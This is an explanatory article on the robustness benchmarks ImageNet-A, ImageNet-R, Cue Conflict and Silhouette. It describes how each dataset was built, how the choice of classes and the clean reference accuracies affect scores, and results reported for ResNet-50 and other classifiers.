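# ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, Cue Conflict and Silhouette: what each test probes and how the choice of classes changes the results

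## What the four tests are and what they measure against

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, Cue Conflict and Silhouette are four sets of test images for image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Researchers use them to check whether a classifier trained on ordinary photographs still recognises objects when the pictures change. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a standard classifier got wrong. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects. Each Cue Conflict picture shows one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and each Silhouette picture shows an object as a solid black shape on a white background.

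All four tests take their classes from ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled photographs. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), the full collection reached over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, and an annual contest that began in 2010 made a subset of 1,000 classes the standard test. This subset, also called ImageNet-1K, is what researchers usually mean by "ImageNet". It has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R use 200 of the 1,000 classes, while Cue Conflict and Silhouette use 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and knife, so a score depends partly on which answers the scorer allows.

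### From an image to one answer

The usual baseline in this literature is ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that slides small learned filters across the image) dating from 2015. For each image it computes 1,000 numbers, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities, which Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, write in essentially this form:

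$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f_y(x))}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(f_k(x))}$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the logit for class $y$ on image $x$, and $K$ is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. The answer is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) includes such an output for a photograph of a cat: 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox and 3.3% Siamese cat, so the model's answer is tabby cat. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and a gap of about 1.4 makes tabby cat four times as probable as grey fox.

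Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's most probable class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five most probable classes. The standard ResNet-50 in the same paper reaches 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Some papers instead report the error rate, which *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) defines as the fraction of images whose correct label is missing from the top one or top five predictions.

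Scoring a classifier requires choosing its label space, the set of classes it can answer with. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture for which a model ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third. Over the full label space, the model answers rabbit and is wrong. Restricted scoring ignores all classes outside a test's subset. If the subset is cat and dog, the same logits yield cat, and the answer counts as right. For Cue Conflict and Silhouette, the scorer instead maps the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the 16 categories. The categories cover very different numbers of classes. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) counts 110 under dog and only one under knife.

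### Why a shifted score needs a clean one

The ordinary ImageNet test uses photographs from the same source as the training set. Shifted tests instead use images that differ from those the model learned from, and any such difference is called a distribution shift. According to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), shifted tests became popular because models had begun to match or beat people on ordinary test images, and it was becoming clear that they did so partly through shortcuts, which are regularities that the training and test images happen to share.

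A model's score on shifted images means little by itself, because a model that does badly on drawings may also be mediocre on photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because it loses 5 points to the shift, while the second loses 14.

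Simple subtraction isn't quite enough either, since accuracy on ordinary photographs tends to predict accuracy on shifted ones. Taori and colleagues therefore fit a curve, $\beta$, through the results of models with no special training for robustness, and use it to read off the shifted accuracy one would expect from a given standard accuracy. What a model $f$ achieves beyond that is its effective robustness:

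$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. A model with $\rho = 0$ does exactly as well under the shift as its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect.

Both calculations need a clean reference accuracy measured on the same classes as the shifted test. For ImageNet-R, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50 has an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions. Accuracy therefore falls from 92.1% to 36.1%, a drop of 56 points. Using the model's 76.1% accuracy over all 1,000 classes as the reference would give a drop of only 40 points. The 200 classes are easier to tell apart, partly because they were chosen to avoid pairs that look nearly alike, such as the Norwich terrier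 and the Norfolk terrier.

Even the matched reference is an approximation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) points out that the renditions have no direct clean counterparts. An embroidered lighthouse, for example, is not an altered copy of a photograph, so the comparison is between two sets of different pictures.

The reference for ImageNet-A is similar. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) put the accuracy of ordinary classifiers on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes at 90% or higher. They also estimate that their own graduate students classify about 90% of the ImageNet-A images correctly. The human estimate is as important as the classifier figure, because a low score counts against a model only if people can still recognise the images.

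Silhouette and Cue Conflict both derive from 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, and accuracy on those photographs is the reference for both tests. Geirhos and colleagues replaced any photograph that one of the four networks in their 2018 study got wrong, so the reference accuracy of those four is close to 100% by design. Any other network has to be run on the original photographs before its drop in accuracy can be interpreted.

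### Shape, texture and two hypotheses

The two laboratory tests come out of a dispute about how networks recognise objects. Geirhos and colleagues use "cue" for a property of the object in the picture, such as its colour, and "feature" for what a network has learned. They define the silhouette as the "bounding contour of an object in 2D". Shape is broader and includes all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline, such as the edges of a car's doors. A network that depended on inner contours could therefore use shape heavily and still fail on silhouettes.

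Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning that its statistical make-up is the same everywhere in the region. Fur easily fits this definition. So does a picture packed with bottles, though a single bottle does not, and the 2018 study used such pictures as textures for man-made objects. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a texture in this sense can contain small local shapes. Kim and colleagues instead define texture as a pattern that repeats in patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, whether it belongs to the whole object or to a part. Under their definition, an iPod and a comic book have the same rectangular outline but differ in their local shape.

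The common view in the mid-2010s was that a network combines edges into parts, and parts into whole objects, until it can recognise an object by its shape. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis. Visualisations of a network's later layers supported it, since they often highlight object parts. These networks were also good at predicting activity in the brain regions that people use to recognise objects, which supported the hypothesis because shape is the most important cue for people.

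The rival texture hypothesis is that networks rely more on surface patterns than on global shape. Networks can still classify images whose overall layout is scrambled, and they do badly on sketches, which keep the shape but lose the texture. Further evidence comes from BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge restricted to small image patches. A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels reaches 86.4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Accuracy is still 70.0% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are far too small to hold an object's outline.

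BagNets show that local patterns are nearly sufficient for ImageNet, but not what an unrestricted network does when texture and shape are both available. Geirhos and colleagues designed Cue Conflict to test this. The texture and shape hypotheses differ on which cue mainly decides the network's answer, and both allow for the network using the other cue as well.

### The four tests side by side

| Test | What varies | How the images came about | Images | Classes | Chance level | Usual score |
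|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Difficulty: unusual scenes, misleading backgrounds | Found photographs, kept only if ResNet-50 failed on them | 7,500 | 200 | 0.5% | Top-1 accuracy |
| ImageNet-R | Medium and style | Found pictures of art, toys and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 | 0.5% | Top-1 accuracy or error |
| Cue Conflict | Texture, which contradicts the shape | Made by software that transfers one image's texture to another | 1,280 | 16 | 6.25% | Shape bias |
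| Silhouette | Everything inside the outline, now black | Made by blacking out objects in photographs | 160 | 16 | 6.25% | Accuracy over 16 categories |

The chance levels are the accuracy expected from guessing uniformly at random among a test's own classes, 1 in 200 or 1 in 16 depending on the test. Cue Conflict, however, is usually scored by shape bias rather than accuracy. Shape bias is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture. All other answers are ignored. Random guessing would match shape and texture equally often and give a shape bias of about 50%, so a value well below that indicates a preference for texture.

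The sets also differ greatly in precision. Each Silhouette picture accounts for 0.625 of a percentage point of accuracy, so small differences between models on that test are hard to interpret.

Papers often report all four together. Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*, give these figures for an ordinary ResNet-50: 76.4% on ImageNet, 2.0% on ImageNet-A, 36.2% on ImageNet-R, 54.38% on Silhouette and 18.20% on Cue Conflict. These figures don't rank the tests by difficulty. The 76.4% is not the proper clean reference for any of the other four. The 2.0% is low because ImageNet-A excludes images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The Silhouette figure is 87 images out of 160. The 18.20% is an accuracy over all the Cue Conflict images, so it isn't comparable to the 22.1% shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues found for ResNet-50,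 because shape bias leaves out every answer that matched neither cue.

### Found images and manufactured images

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if it relies on unmodified images, and synthetic if it involves modifying existing images specifically to test robustness. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are natural by this definition, because their makers found the images and did not alter them. People made the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R, but not to test a classifier. Cue Conflict and Silhouette are synthetic.

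The pictures in ImageNet-A are natural, but its makers selected them to lower classifiers' accuracy, so *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) examines the dataset apart from other natural shifts. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, like the dataset but object to the phrase "natural adversarial examples". They argue that the pictures are simply hard, whereas an adversarial example in machine learning is an image with a tiny, deliberate perturbation that flips the model's answer.

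In a found image, many things differ at once (the background, lighting, pose and medium), so it is unclear what caused a failure. A manufactured image changes something known, but it may look unlike anything in the training set, which alone makes networks perform badly. Geirhos and colleagues note that a poor score on their own silhouettes and edge drawings could reflect how unfamiliar the images look as much as an inability to use shape.

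Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 settings and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the more sweeping version of this claim, because training on artificially altered images improved accuracy on ImageNet-R.

Researchers still group the tests in different ways. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) classes both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as natural distribution shifts, with ImageNet as the reference. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) place ImageNet-A under robustness and ImageNet-R under the recognition of concepts. They use Cue Conflict to measure a model's bias, which may or may not explain its accuracy on other tests. The 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues compares models with people on 17 shifted datasets, including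 Cue Conflict and Silhouette. Chang Ortega and colleagues also use Cue Conflict to judge how human-like a model is, measuring it against the human shape bias of about 96% rather than against chance or clean accuracy.

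## ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified

ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and a classifier can get many of them right through shortcuts, such as labeling any image with a green pasture "cow". Hendrycks and colleagues call a cue like the pasture spurious. To keep such cues from inflating scores, they used adversarial filtration, running a fixed classifier over a large pool of candidate images and discarding every image it classified correctly. Researchers had already filtered text datasets this way, mainly to remove the easiest examples. Hendrycks and colleagues used the method to collect images and kept only the hardest.

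### From 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 80

The candidate photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where users post and label pictures of animals. The ordinary ImageNet test set was too small because it has only 50 images per class, and the filter would have left none for some classes.

Two ResNet-50s, both trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, filtered the images. One was then trained further on the new test's 200 classes. The other kept its 1,000 outputs, but only those for the 200 classes counted. Each network classified ten crops of every image (five patches and their mirror images). An image was removed if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

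Some errors, such as mix-ups between Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others among the remaining images, so a second filter let each confusion appear at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then checked the shortlist by hand and kept clear, correctly labelled images that showed only one of the classes. The work took several months and produced 7,500 images.

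For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925 of them, about 11%. The limit on repeated confusions, which allows each wrong answer at most 15 times, cut these to 1,452. The students picked 80, although they could have picked hundreds more with more time. The final set contains about one in a thousand of the original dragonfly photographs, so a score on it is a poor measure of how often a classifier fails on dragonflies in general.

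The filter also removed photographs that ResNet-50 recognised without spurious cues, such as a dragonfly it identified by its wings rather than by the pond. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) points out that its own filtering algorithm may likewise remove genuinely easy examples along with those that contain spurious cues.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much ImageNet-A differs from ordinary ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of the features that a network computes from two sets of images. The distance is about 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them.

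### Which 200 classes

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the classes so that any confusion among them would be a glaring error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out rare classes (snow leopard), products that had changed a lot since 2012 (iPod), vague classes (spiral) and classes that often serve as a backdrop (valley). They also avoided classes that tend to overlap. For example, they included bee but not honeycomb, bee house or bee eater. They kept only five of ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds.

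These rules left room for judgement. The set includes cliff and volcano, though both are natural backdrops. It also includes Persian cat and lynx, though confusing two kinds of cat is a much smaller mistake than confusing a cat with a candle.

### What the failures look like

After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring kinds of failure, including one caused by the background. Because a classifier learns to connect a whole image with a label, it can associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. A hummingbird feeder alone can lead it to answer "hummingbird".

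"Natural Adversarial Examples" attributes other errors, including some on dragonflies, to colour and texture. One model confidently labelled a picture "banana" but gave the right answer after the colours were changed.

Classifiers also apply some classes too broadly. They may mistake thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders), metal for a sundial, or a digital clock for a keyboard or calculator. Sometimes the prediction changes with the framing of the photograph. For pictures of a swimming alligator, the predictions included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

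Heatmaps illustrate some of these failures. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the dataset's makers, explains that they trace the predicted class back to the image through gradients. Red marks regions that count towards the prediction, and blue marks those that count against it. Such a map can show that a plank of wood contributed to the answer "nail", but not whether the plank's colour, grain or outline did so. Hendrycks and colleagues identified the types of failure mostly by inspecting images. They don't report how common each type is, and apart from the recoloured picture, they made few changes to images that would confirm a cause.

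### Scores from 2019 to 2021

The table gives the main results that Hendrycks and colleagues reported between 2019 and 2021. These results are now of historical interest, since models trained on web-scale data have scored far higher.

| Model | What distinguishes it | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | Baseline | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | Training on images with small, harmful perturbations | 1.68% |
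| ResNet-50 with AugMix | Training on mixtures of altered versions of an image | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 with Mixup | Training on blends of two images and their labels | 6.6% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | Training on images with a piece of another pasted in | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on Places365 | Earlier training on pictures of scenes | 1.56% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Earlier training on about 14 million images | 11.41% |
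| ResNet-152 | More layers | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-50 | Redesigned building blocks | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | Redesigned blocks and more layers | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | A vision transformer, which uses no convolutions | 28.2% |
| People | Estimate for the makers' graduate students | About 90% |

The baseline accuracy isn't zero because Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 for it. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.00% for an already trained ResNet-50. Training the same design again therefore raises accuracy by only about 2 points, so nearly all the errors occur with more than one set of weights.

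Changing the training images raised accuracy by about 5 points at most. Stylized-ImageNet, which is meant to make networks rely less on texture, added only 0.13 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the baseline on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%, where its top-1 accuracy stayed below 2% and its top-5 accuracy below 5%. This suggests that the pictures share no simple quirk that a ResNet-50 can quickly learn to handle. However, the training set had only about 30 images per class, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a ResNet-50 could learn from a larger set of such images.

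Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising path, since larger and redesigned networks did best. But their comparison doesn't completely isolate architecture. As they acknowledge, DeiT also trains with Mixup, which by itself gave ResNets about 4 points. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) later compared two sets of public weights for ResNet-50. The older set scored 0.21% on ImageNet-A, and the newer one, trained with more data augmentation, scored 16.62%. Better training alone thus took a plain ResNet-50 past the Res2Net-50 in the table.

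### Errors that carry over to other networks

Hendrycks and colleagues' main defence of ImageNet-A is that models that had no part in selecting the images also misclassify them. Otherwise, the dataset would only record one model's mistakes. They didn't assume that the errors would transfer, because in filtered text datasets, examples that the language model BERT got wrong did not reliably fool the weaker GPT-1. Images with artificial perturbations also mostly fool only networks of the same family as the one they were made for.

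The ImageNet-A photographs caused errors in a much wider range of networks. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with a different layout from ResNet-50, scored 2.16%, about 90 points below its accuracy on ordinary photographs. The older AlexNet and VGG-16 scored 1.77% and 2.63%. Even DeiT-base, whose architecture has little in common with ResNet-50's, misclassified more than 70% of the images. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks of the time shared weaknesses.

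Taori and colleagues found a pattern that limits this conclusion. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes, the curve bent sharply at ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ordinary photographs came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. On distribution-shift tests whose images were not selected because a model misclassified them, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly.

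They compare this with SWAG, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning in text. When SWAG was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT reached 86%. They argue that adversarial filtration can produce tests that are hard only for an existing class of models.

Both findings can hold, since the networks of 2019 shared these errors and somewhat better networks quickly stopped making many of them. But because of the bend, a rise from 2% to 18% on ImageNet-A may accompany a gain of no more than two points on ordinary photographs. Below the bend, the order of the models can even reverse. In tests by Taesiri and colleagues, AlexNet got 56.16% on ImageNet and the older ResNet-50 got 75.75%, but on ImageNet-A AlexNet got 1.75% and ResNet-50 only 0.21%. AlexNet scored higher there because it wasn't used to filter the photographs, not because it is more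 robust.

### Background, object size and position

The filter kept images that the two ResNet-50s misclassified, so nobody controlled what made them difficult. Li and colleagues suspected that the backgrounds were partly responsible. They compared the stingray and red fox classes in ImageNet and ImageNet-A and noticed that the ImageNet-A objects often took up less of the picture and had more cluttered surroundings. Some surroundings were also unusual, such as a shore instead of water for the stingray. They then drew heatmaps for 100 random ImageNet-A images. The network they used classified only 6 of these correctly, and in about 70% of the failures, the region highlighted for the wrong answer did not overlap the object.

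Li and colleagues next had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each picture, and ran the networks on only what was inside the box. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. Some of this gain is an artefact, because a score of zero can only go up, but retraining the network alone had added only about 2 points. EfficientNet-B7, a stronger network that was not used to select the images, also improved, from 38.09% to 49.29%.

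Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the crop fills the network's input. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and fed them to ResNet-50 at close to their original scale, which gave an accuracy of 16.94%. By this estimate, removing the background accounts for about 17 points and enlarging the object for about 8 more. Size mattered most for the smallest objects. On 868 images whose object spanned at most an eighth of the frame, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

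The volunteers also discarded 127 faulty images, or 1.7%, because they showed objects of several categories or the labelled object was unrecognisable even to someone who knew the label. One "ambulance" picture contained no ambulance, and one labelled "pug" also showed a Rottweiler. Errors at this rate can't explain scores of 2% or even 28%, but they lower the highest achievable score to slightly below 100%.

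Taesiri and colleagues got a similar gain without boxes. The standard preparation scales an image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops the central 224 by 224 square. Enlarging the image before this crop raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to as much as 14.58%. The original filter could not detect images that become easy when enlarged, because its ten crops move the window without changing the scale.

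This works because the objects are mostly near the middle. Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in and out at nine positions and, at each position, counted an image as solved if any scale gave the right answer. The central position scored about 25 points higher than the worst one on ImageNet-A, but only 1 to 5 points higher on ImageNet and ImageNet-R. They call this a centre bias and warn that a model could improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom to the centre rather than to recognise unusual objects. Off-centre objects are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

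In the same study, when ResNet-50 could try 324 combinations of scale and position, at least one answer was right for 66.68% of the ImageNet-A images. This figure needs careful interpretation, because 324 independent random guesses among 200 classes would include the right label for about 80% of images. The result for the 36 most useful combinations is more informative. ResNet-50 reached 55.68% with these, while Taesiri and colleagues put random guessing at 18%. However, they needed the correct labels to pick those combinations.

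They also tried a method that needs no labels, which was to classify many enlarged views and keep the most confident answer. It raised ResNet-50 to 16.11% on ImageNet-A, and lowered it from 75.75% to 73.24% on ordinary ImageNet. Two other findings fit the idea that small objects and clutter are a large part of the difficulty:

- An object detector found more objects per picture in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet photographs of the same classes.
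- *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that a larger input (320 instead of 224 pixels) raised four modified ResNets from 12–14% to 19–22%, and offers small objects as the likely reason.

The explanation may not extend to every kind of model, because zooming to the centre lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the internet. Taesiri and colleagues suspect that CLIP already does something internally that is equivalent to zooming.

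In all these experiments the pictures are still the ones that the filter selected. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, instead started from ordinary ImageNet photographs. They cut out each object with its bounding box, filled the hole by software, and pasted the object back at a chosen size, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or one from a random other image. An ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 76.13% on the unaltered photographs, gave these results:

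| Object size in a 224-pixel frame | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.87% | 64.16% | 46.58% | 46.57% |
| 84 pixels | 56.46% | 52.47% | 28.44% | 27.37% |
| 56 pixels | 38.62% | 32.53% | 8.71% | 7.03% |

Moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points. Halving its width and height from 112 to 56 pixels lowered accuracy by 27 points even on its own background, and a random background lowered it by another 30. The pasted rectangles look artificial, which probably lowers all the scores somewhat. Still, small size and a random background together brought ResNet-50 below 10% on objects that no one had selected for difficulty.

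A low score on ImageNet-A is poor evidence that a network relies on texture. The photographs show each object with its natural texture and shape, so a wrong answer doesn't indicate which of the two the network used. If the object is small, such as a fox that covers a twentieth of the frame, the network may have detected neither.

Background and object size don't explain all of the errors. Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 ImageNet-A pictures cropped so that the object takes up about as much space as in ordinary ImageNet. They left out the tiniest objects and any crop that ResNet-50 could recognise. The best network they tested, a version of EfficientNet-B7, scored 49.57%. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. They had first practised on the classes and reached at least 90% on ordinary photographs, a threshold that two other volunteers missed.

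Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the objects themselves, which may be partly hidden, degraded or seen from an odd angle. They also discuss two of ResNet-50's failures. The network misclassified a monarch butterfly behind gauze, possibly because of the texture, and labelled a red fox a flamingo, perhaps because of its unusual shape. They based both explanations on looking at the pictures and did not test either.

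## ImageNet-R: art, toys and drawings of ImageNet objects

ImageNet-R (short for ImageNet-Renditions) contains images of objects that people have painted, drawn, sewn, folded or carved, whereas ImageNet-A contains only photographs of real objects. A dragonfly in ImageNet-R may consist of ink lines, coloured thread or folded paper, and so lack the colours and surface of a living insect.

People cope well with this kind of change. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, and other experiments in which chimpanzees recognised line drawings. They give no human accuracy for ImageNet-R, though they estimated it at 90% for ImageNet-A.

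### Photographs only

ImageNet-R contains renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings and drawings. A classifier trained on ImageNet has seen few of these because ImageNet's annotators were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc."

Some renditions got into ImageNet despite the rule. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions and applied them to ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The classifiers labelled about 1.2% of the images as renditions and a further 9.6% as unclear. That is an average of about 15 renditions per class, but some classes have far more. Triceratops, for example, has many because nobody can photograph a live one.

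### From search query to test image

Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr, pairing the name of a class with a word for a medium or style, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Other search words included "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "plush object", "sculpture", "tattoo" and "video game". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then selected the pictures that were renditions of the class. Graduate students checked these and removed any that had a wrong label or showed objects of several classes.

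The set also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, an earlier collection of about 50,000 drawings of ImageNet objects. Hendrycks and colleagues left out mirrored duplicates, all-black pictures, and the incorrectly collected "pirate ship" drawings. Reporting gains on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch therefore counts some drawings twice.

The finished set has an average of 150 images per class. The images were chosen without a classifier, so ResNet-50 is not at the special disadvantage it has on ImageNet-A and is a fair baseline.

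Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 ImageNet-R images by hand and counted 859 renditions, 119 ambiguous cases and 22 ordinary photographs. They decided mainly by whether the object's fine texture survived. A tattoo counted as ambiguous if much of the hand or back was visible, as did a sculpture surrounded by real objects. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because a single annotator did the labelling, and when two more annotators relabelled 3,000 images from another dataset, the majority agreed with the original labels 93% of the time.

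These impurities can't explain why ResNet-50 classifies only 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly, compared with 92.1% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. Its accuracy on the clear renditions would be about 42% if it got every unclear picture and photograph wrong, and about 26% if it got them all right. Both figures are at least 50 points below its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Which 200 classes

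Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 classes for several reasons. They wanted to avoid classes such as triceratops, for which ImageNet already has many renditions. As with ImageNet-A, they also wanted every error to be glaring. Having fewer near-identical classes made the pictures easier to label correctly. Finally, they needed classes with enough renditions, so they included strawberry but not radiator, which was harder to find renditions of.

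The last criterion favours things that people like to depict. In the official class lists, 112 of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R are animals, compared with 75 in ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R includes goldfish, pizza, castle and electric guitar, while ImageNet-A has more household and street objects, such as nail, toaster and manhole cover.

The two sets are easy to confuse, since both have 200 classes and largely the same makers. But matching the lists by their WordNet codes, the identifiers that ImageNet uses for its classes, shows that they share only 86:

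| Classes | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | 86 | Dragonfly, accordion, school bus, volcano |
| Only in ImageNet-R | 114 | Goldfish, zebra, strawberry, pizza |
| Only in ImageNet-A | 114 | Nail, sundial, toaster, manhole cover |
| In at least one set | 314 | |

Hendrycks and colleagues add to the confusion in a later version of the ImageNet-A paper, where the appendix section "ImageNet-A Classes" mistakenly gives the ImageNet-R list before the correct one. Anyone who copies the first list will leave out 114 of ImageNet-A's classes.

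The rules for choosing classes were also looser for ImageNet-R. It includes leopard, cheetah and snow leopard, the last of which ImageNet-A excludes as a rare class. It has 31 dog breeds, compared with five in ImageNet-A, including the toy poodle and the standard poodle, which differ mostly in size. A cartoon of a poodle on a blank page gives little indication of size, so confusing the two is not a glaring error.

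A model's scores on the two tests can therefore differ partly because the classes differ. A direct comparison would have to use only the 86 shared classes.

### Error rates in 2020

Hendrycks and colleagues reported top-1 error rates on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes and on the renditions. The gap is the error rate on renditions minus the error rate on photographs.

| Model | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap (points) |
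|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50 with CBAM (self-attention) | 7.0% | 63.2% | 56.2 |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
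| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |

The largest improvement came from data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. One such method, AugMix, randomly combines simple operations such as shifting the picture, reducing the number of tones or inverting the bright tones.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, a method for distorting training photographs, in the same paper as ImageNet-R. It passes each photograph through a network that outputs an image, and damages the network at random in the process. It may set some weights to zero, flip their sign, or transpose or filter the signals between layers. The photograph comes out strangely coloured, smeared or patterned, but the object is still recognisable. They used two networks, one built to sharpen low-resolution pictures and one built to compress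 pictures. Each produces one distorted copy of the whole training set, and the classifier trains on both copies together with the originals.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried distorting images with a small untrained network, drawing new random weights for every batch. This gave an error of 57.6% on renditions, about the same as the 57.8% with the two trained networks. Using all three networks together gave 56.0%. The variety of the distortions seems to matter more than anything the networks have learned about images.

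AugMix alone lowered the error on renditions by 5.0 points and DeepAugment alone by 6.1. Together they lowered it by 10.7, almost the sum of the two, while the error on photographs hardly changed. Training on Stylized-ImageNet lowered the error on renditions by about 5 points, and speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor, lowered it by less than 2.

Larger networks also did better. ResNet-152 (60 million parameters) had an error 5.2 points lower than ResNet-50 (25.5 million) on renditions, but only 1.1 points lower on photographs. The best network in the study trained only on the standard ImageNet images was ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet with 88 million parameters. With both augmentations, its error on renditions fell from 57.5% to 47.9%.

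Pretraining on the 14 million photographs of ImageNet-21K lowered the error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points. The same pretraining raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 9 points, so more photographs seem to help much more with unusual photographs than with art. A network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures reached an error of 24.2% on ImageNet-R, but Instagram, unlike ImageNet, has plenty of art.

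### When a worse model has a smaller gap

Adversarial training has the smallest gap in the table, 43.5 points, but the highest error on renditions, 68.6%. Its gap is 12.5 points smaller than the plain ResNet-50's because its error is higher by 17.2 points on photographs and by only 4.7 points on renditions.

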